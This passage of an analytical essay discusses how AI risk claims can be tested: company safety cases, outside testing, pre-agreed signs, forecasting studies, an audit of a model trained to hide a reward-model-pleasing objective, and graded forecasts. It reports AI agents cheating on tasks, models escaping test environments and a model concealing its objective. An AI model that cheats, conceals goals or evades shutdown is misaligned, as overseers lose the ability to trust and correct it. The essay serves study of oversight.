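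Who judges the case matters as much as its structure. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, from April 2025, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. All of these people work for or govern the company that wants to release the model. The EU's AI Act adds some outside pressure, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company protects against the risks of models the Act covers. But an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that the Act mostly leaves developers to evaluate their own general-purpose models. A nuclear operator, by contrast, has to convince a regulator that can keep the plant shut.

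The Knight essay also objects to the content of these cases. Many rest on an inability argument, that a model is not capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The essay argues that harm comes from how people, organisations and machines interact. Its example is a chatbot user who talks for so long that the safety training wears off, a use that developers had not anticipated. The people who know most about such harms often work outside AI companies. The objection is strong against relying on tests of the model alone, but weaker against a case like the one above, which also covers monitoring and containment. Even that case would miss a harm its writers had not thought of.

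### Company tests and outside tests

Companies do publish findings that are inconvenient for them. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its model Astra had reached the company's own "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, meaning that, given the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI therefore had to add stronger safeguards before release. The finding also advertised the model's ability, so it is weaker evidence of candour than an admission that a safeguard had failed.

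A company's omissions are harder to judge. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that most of their comments concerned how the research would look. Another former researcher said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its dangers. Both accounts are anonymous and concern one company, but if they are accurate, its published results will look better than the full set, even when every published number is correct.

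Outside testers avoid that filter. In early December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public record of how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Gray Swan tested models from competing companies on the same 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
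| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A company's report on its own models could not provide this comparison, because each company chooses its own tests. The two Google models differ almost eightfold, which suggests that a developer's general description of its safety methods is a poor guide to any particular model.

The averages can hide a much higher rate of cheating in one scenario, which would matter to someone whose work resembled it. If every scenario had the same number of runs, a model that cheated in 20 percent of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would also score 0.8 percent. Repeating the same 25 scenarios thousands of times gives a precise average for them but little information about other scenarios. Developers may also train their models on situations like the published ones, so a score can improve faster than behaviour in other situations.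 Gray Swan is a security company, so it gains when people worry about unsafe AI, although that gives it no obvious reason to favour one developer over another.

Cheating on a task is also a behavioural signature, and it is no better a basis for predicting a catastrophe than an edited shutdown script is. The tracker ranks models on this one kind of misbehaviour, which is useful to someone choosing between them today.

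Outside testers mostly see finished products. A company can watch a model throughout its training, test it with its safeguards removed and examine systems it never releases. The most dangerous behaviour may appear first inside the company, as it did when OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment. Outsiders can check those results only if the company grants access. OpenAI has asked governments to strengthen public institutions that would test models before release and to support independent assessments. The 2024 agreements with the American institute were a step towards this, but they were voluntary.

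## How AI risk claims could be held to account

Even an outside tester with full access to a company's models could not check a claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of ending humanity this century. But people who make or reject such claims usually also have views on related questions, such as what AI will be able to do by 2030 or how well researchers can detect a dangerous model. Researchers have found several ways to test those views, some of which bear more directly on the catastrophe than others.

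### Signs agreed in advance

Suppose a believer gives a 20 percent chance that advanced AI poses a catastrophic danger, and a sceptic gives 1 percent. They can look for an event that is more likely if the danger is real and that would happen within a few years, if at all. They write down exactly what would count as the event, a deadline, and who will decide whether it happened. They also agree how likely the event is in each case, say 80 percent if the danger is real and 30 percent if it is not.

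The believer can work out what to conclude by imagining 100 possible worlds. The danger is real in 20 of them, and the sign appears in 16 of those 20. It also appears in 24 of the other 80. So the sign appears in 40 worlds, and the danger is real in 16 of the 40, or 40 percent. Someone who starts with probability *p* and sees the sign should move to:

**0.8p ÷ (0.8p + 0.3(1 − p))**

If the deadline passes without the sign, 0.2 and 0.7 replace 0.8 and 0.3.

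| | Believer | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 1% |
| The sign appears | 40% | 2.6% |
| The sign does not appear | 6.7% | 0.3% |

If the sign appears, the gap between the two people's estimates widens from 19 to 37 percentage points. The believer's odds (the chance that the danger is real divided by the chance that it isn't) start about 25 times as high as the sceptic's. The sign multiplies both by 0.8 ÷ 0.3, so that ratio doesn't change, and it wouldn't change if the sign didn't appear either.

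One sign therefore rarely settles an argument between people who interpret it in the same way, but several might. Five signs of this strength would raise the sceptic's probability of danger from 1 to 58 percent and the believer's to 97 percent. If none of the five appeared, the believer's would drop to 0.05 percent. These figures assume that the signs share no cause other than the danger, unlike the four AI test results in the persuasion tournament.

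Agreeing in advance on what would lower an estimate also rules out excuses. In 1999 Henry Blodget could describe any loss at Amazon as an investment. A believer in AI risk who has agreed to drop to 7 percent if a predicted sign doesn't appear can't later explain its absence by suggesting that AI systems are hiding their abilities.

The method can show whether people revise their views as they promised, but not whether the 80 and 30 percent figures are right. Nobody can count how often the sign appears across many safe and dangerous futures, so the figures depend on agreement between the two people, who could both be wrong. If the sign were actually 70 percent likely without any danger, seeing it should move the believer only from 20 to 22 percent.

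A believer could game the method by proposing a sign so extreme that its absence barely changes their estimate of the danger. If the sign has a 2 percent chance of appearing when the danger is real and a 0.1 percent chance when it isn't, its absence lowers a 20 percent estimate only to 19.7 percent. Readers can spot this if both probabilities are written down. A company can also influence the result. If the sign is that an outside tester finds a dangerous ability, the company can make this less likely by refusing the tester access.

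### What divided the believers and the sceptics

The Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 persuasion tournament, looked for such signs with real believers and sceptics in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The institute recruited 11 sceptics, all of whom had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1 percent. Nine of them were superforecasters. The 11 people in the "concerned" group were mostly AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project.

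The two groups read, argued online and made forecasts for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other group. Both had to summarise the other's position and suggest events that might change their minds. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas, and the organisers turned the most promising into questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030.

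The sceptics and the concerned group disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for a million years. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them credited the attention that governments and the public had begun to give AI risk, so even this small convergence was partly a response to the news.

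The gap between the groups does not seem to come from misunderstanding, because in a survey at the end each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other would have. Sceptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, and that theory deserves little weight without real cases. The concerned group thought that humanity's survival would require many things to go right, and that companies have strong incentives to be careless.

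The table shows the median answers to five of the questions. A concerned participant who started at 25 percent, or a sceptic who started at 0.1 percent, would learn little from an event that barely changes their estimate.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event: concerned | Chance of the event: sceptics | Risk estimate if it happens: concerned | Risk estimate if it happens: sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
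| Testers conclude that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% | 1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% | 1% |
| Two major powers are at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% | 0.2% |
| The American economy grows by 4% a year on average | 25% | 10% | 25% | 0.1% |

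Although people often discuss economic growth as a sign of powerful AI, the growth question was one of six that would not have changed the median participant's estimate in either group. The question about testers reduced the disagreement between the groups most. In the pair with the median result, the sceptic's estimate was 0.2 percent and the concerned participant's was 22.9 percent. If testers found the three abilities, this gap would widen from 22.7 to about 30 points, and if they did not, it would narrow to about 19. Rosenberg and colleagues gave the finding a 22 percent chance, a compromise between the two forecasts. With that weighting, the gap shrinks by about one point on average, or about 5 percent on the logarithmic scale they use.

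The sceptics could hardly have expected a bigger change in their estimates. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent can't consistently give more than a 10 percent chance to an event that would raise the estimate to 1 percent, because 10 percent of 1 percent is the whole 0.1 percent. A sceptic can also start with an estimate so low that no sign matters. At one in a billion, even a sign 1,000 times as likely in a dangerous world as in a safe one raises the estimate only to one in a million.

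Even the best question had problems. Some concerned participants said they would worry less if testers found the three abilities, because the finding would show that the tests worked and leave time to respond. The definition of evading shutdown is also loose, and people who disagree about AI will probably disagree about how to read it. It might include an AI that pays several cloud companies to run spare copies of itself, or it might require breaking into private computers, which is much harder.

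For both the sceptics and the concerned group, the most informative question with an answer by 2030 was whether their own peers would change their minds. The sceptics would take notice if superforecasters became more worried, and the concerned group would if alignment researchers became less worried. Taking peers' views into account is reasonable if they have learned something new, but if every superforecaster waits for the median superforecaster to change their mind, none of them will.

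Much of the disagreement was about timing. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. The concerned group gave 40 percent. So a sceptic who gave 0.12 percent by 2100 was not predicting that AI would turn out to be safe.

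The study had only 22 participants, who spent about ten minutes on most of the questions, so its ranking of the questions is rough. It is better evidence that argument alone changes few minds. Events may change more minds. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) covers a larger panel's answers in the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Over those nine months, both experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of how much AI would affect the world by 2040.

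### Scoring forecasters against each other

Forecasters have little reason to work hard on questions nobody can settle, but reciprocal scoring gives them one. An organiser divides forecasters with good records into two teams that can't communicate, then pays each person an amount that falls with the square of the gap between their forecast and the other team's median. If each forecaster expects the other team to look hard for the truth, the best way to predict that team's median is to do the same.

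Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested whether people forecast as accurately when rewarded for matching a panel of superforecasters as when rewarded for accuracy. They used questions whose answers would be known within a month, on subjects such as the weather, oil prices and Covid cases, and randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy and another for matching the panel, while in the third group accuracy made no difference to the prizes. On a scale where lower is better, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the third group. On a fuller measure, which also used the ranges people gave around their forecasts, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

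This result is encouraging, but the superforecasters on the panel had been offered prizes for accuracy against real outcomes, so the second group was predicting the forecasts of people who were trying to predict something observable. For extinction by 2100, both groups would be guessing each other's forecasts, and nobody would ever find out the answer.

In August 2020 Karger and colleagues used the method on questions closer to that kind. Two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid in 2020, first with no sudden change of policy and then under each of 13 policies or combinations of policies. The difference between the two forecasts is an estimate of each policy's effect, which nobody can observe. The teams ranked the policies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings. Both expected the largest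 effect from combining a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which the forecasters as a whole thought would save more than 40,000 lives.

The forecasts of total deaths could be compared with actual deaths. The forecasters' overall median for 2020 was 280,000, and about 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 had died by the end of September. Some of the policy rankings agree with later studies, which also found that banning gatherings of more than 50 people had a small effect. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, and several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders worked. Karger and colleagues point out that the order the forecasters ranked was stricter than most of the real ones.

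Agreement between the two teams can't reveal an error they share. In Karger and colleagues' mathematical model of the method, each forecaster receives an independent clue that is correct on average. If every clue were too low by 100,000 deaths, every forecast would fall by 100,000. The gaps between the forecasts, and therefore the prizes, would stay the same. Economic forecasters share errors in this way when they all miss a recession.

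Reciprocal scoring can also encourage people to report something they don't believe. Suppose a forecaster expects 380,000 deaths but thinks the other team will say 280,000. She would expect a penalty for the gap of 100,000 if she reported her true belief, and no penalty if she reported 280,000. In an anonymous survey after the Covid exercise, 7 of 19 forecasters admitted that they had sometimes reported numbers that differed from their true beliefs, though by only about 15 percent on average.

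A forecaster might ignore a useful fact because the other team probably hasn't found it, so Karger and colleagues recommend large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5 percent. With a team of 12, the size used in the Covid exercise, it is 28 percent. They also suggest hiding who is on each team so that friends can't agree on an answer, and requiring forecasters to explain their reasoning to their teammates to discourage lazy forecasts.

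In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that these remedies are enough for AI catastrophe. Reciprocal scoring assumes that more effort brings a forecaster closer to the truth, but they think there is too little evidence for effort to help. It also assumes that forecasters have no easier way to predict each other, but anyone who enters a repeat of the persuasion tournament can look up the published medians and expect others to do the same. The method can check whether a forecaster understands what other informed people think, which is useful when groups distrust each other, but it can't check whether any of them is right.

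### Finding a flaw that researchers planted

Fingerprint researchers tested examiners' accuracy on prints whose source the researchers had recorded. AI safety researchers can similarly train a model to have a particular flaw and ask other people to find it. In March 2025 Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic described such an experiment in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*.

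Companies often train a language model using a reward model, a second AI system that scores its answers. Marks and colleagues gave a language model the hidden objective of pleasing reward models, whether or not this served the user. They invented 52 biases that reward models supposedly had, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They added made-up documents describing these biases to the model's training data, then trained it to exploit most of the biases and not to reveal its objective. The model also exploited biases it had only read about, which suggests it had learned the general objective as well as specific habits.

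Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them had access to its internal workings and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the training data, trying to provoke revealing answers, and using tools that break a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts, and failed. Marks and colleagues later showed that prompts could reveal the objective. The model had learned not to reveal it when answering as an assistant, but did so when they made it write the user's side of the conversation.

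The experiment shows that an audit can find a hidden objective, something that usually can't be tested. It provides much weaker evidence about how often audits succeed. Three of the four teams succeeded, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 19 to 99 percent for the success rate, and all four examined the same model. The fourth team may have failed because it had less access, and outside testers often get little more than it had, but a single failure could also have been bad luck.

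The experiment also couldn't measure false alarms, because every model the teams examined had a planted objective. The 2011 fingerprint study included pairs from different fingers so that it could measure them. An auditor who reported a hidden objective in every model would never miss one, but the reports wouldn't help anyone tell which models had one.

A planted flaw is in some ways easier to find than a real one. The teams knew there was something to look for, and the training data contained documents that described the biases in plain English. If a real model develops an unwanted objective, it will probably do so gradually, from rewards spread over a great many examples, and no document will describe it. In other ways a planted flaw may be harder to find, since Marks and colleagues trained their model to conceal its objective and a real flaw may not be hidden at all. But a model more capable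 than its auditors might hide a flaw better than any model the researchers could build.

A company could game such tests by planting only the kinds of flaw that its tools can find. A stronger test would have outsiders choose the flaws and mix the flawed models with clean ones, without telling the auditors how many there were of each. Suppose auditors found the flaw in all of 30 flawed models and raised no alarm about 30 clean ones. The 3/*n* rule implies that they would probably miss fewer than 10 percent of flaws of that kind and raise false alarms about fewer than 10 percent of clean models. Auditors could present those error rates to a court or a regulator, but the 2025 experiment does not give them any error rate to present.

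### Dated predictions, graded in public

Forecasters can also publish specific predictions with dates and let people grade them later. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario released in April 2025 by the non-profit AI Futures Project, describes AI automating computer programming and then becoming far more capable than humans during 2027. It includes many numerical predictions so that people can check it as events unfold.

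*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compared the speed of real progress with the speed in the AI 2027 scenario. If the scenario has a figure rising by ten points in a year and it rises by five, the pace is 50 percent. It put progress at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. At that rate, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The project's adjustments for slower growth in computing power moved this range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

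Some predictions were inaccurate. In the scenario, AI solved 85 percent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5 percent, up from a starting point of 72 percent, which was less than a fifth of the predicted progress. OpenAI's annual revenue rate reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted for the leading company, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted.

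The overall grade depends heavily on how the graders combine the results. The 65 percent figure is close to the average across categories of prediction. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 percent, and their median is 84 percent. The authors thought this gave computing power too much weight, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned it. They also found an error in a graph published with the scenario. The length of programming task that AI could complete was growing at 66 percent of the pace in the published graph, but at 104 percent of the pace in the graph their model should have produced.

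*Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) graded the scenario again and put progress at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. This time it left out some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, which had been among the worst misses, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power, which had mostly been on pace. It called the scenario's account of mid-2026 more of a miss, because China had apparently not merged its AI projects as the scenario described.

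The authors deserve credit for publishing all this, including results that count against them. But they chose the measures, the weights and which predictions to drop, and an outsider could have chosen differently. Many of the written predictions were also easy. The authors note that one passage, on how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true when they published it.

Outsiders have begun to grade predictions too. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assesses an influential 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. The scorecard rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. It also lists in advance the evidence that would reverse each verdict, so the grader can be held to account as well.

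A count of successful predictions means little without a benchmark for how hard the predictions were. Abbot Smith made this objection to a batting average for intelligence estimates, and it also applies to the annual State of AI Report. The report has graded 69 of its own predictions and found 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48 percent, or 57 percent with half credit for the partial hits.

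Comparing several forecasters on the same events helps hold AI risk claims to account. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey whose respondents expected AI to solve 88 percent of the SWE-bench problems by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 81 percent. Respondents also expected AI companies to earn only about half of what those companies actually earned. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups and himself against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts did better, and only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a small margin.

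Actual progress therefore fell between the scenario's pace and what most forecasters expected. Like the answers to the persuasion tournament's short-range questions, this is good evidence about who understands the speed of AI progress but weak evidence about catastrophe. People also choose whether to publish predictions, so those with the worst judgment may have no record to grade.

### Promises that a company could be seen to break

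People can grade AI companies' public promises about their own conduct if the promises are precise enough. A promise to "take precautions in proportion to the risk" is compatible with almost anything a company does. Suppose a company instead promises that its staff will not use a new model until an outside tester has had access to it for ten working days, and lets the tester publish the dates when the tester got access and staff began using the model. If those dates are four days apart, the company has broken its promise.

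Outsiders can hold a company to a numerical commitment only if they can check whether it was met. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to spend, over four years, 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far on controlling superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and *Fortune* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything like that share. OpenAI had published no figures that outsiders could use to verify this.

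A publication deadline is easier to check. In February 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI released a draft safety framework and promised a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, pointed out in May that the deadline had passed without one. Anyone could confirm that the document was late, but that didn't show whether the final version would make xAI's models any safer.

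Companies can avoid breaking promises by making only easy ones, or by changing a promise shortly before it would take effect. A company that has promised to pause if its model reaches a certain ability can redefine that ability during testing. To prevent this, it could promise several months' notice of any change, and outsiders could keep dated copies of every version. A safety case could likewise state, for each claim, what result would make the company withdraw it and name someone outside the company who would see that result.
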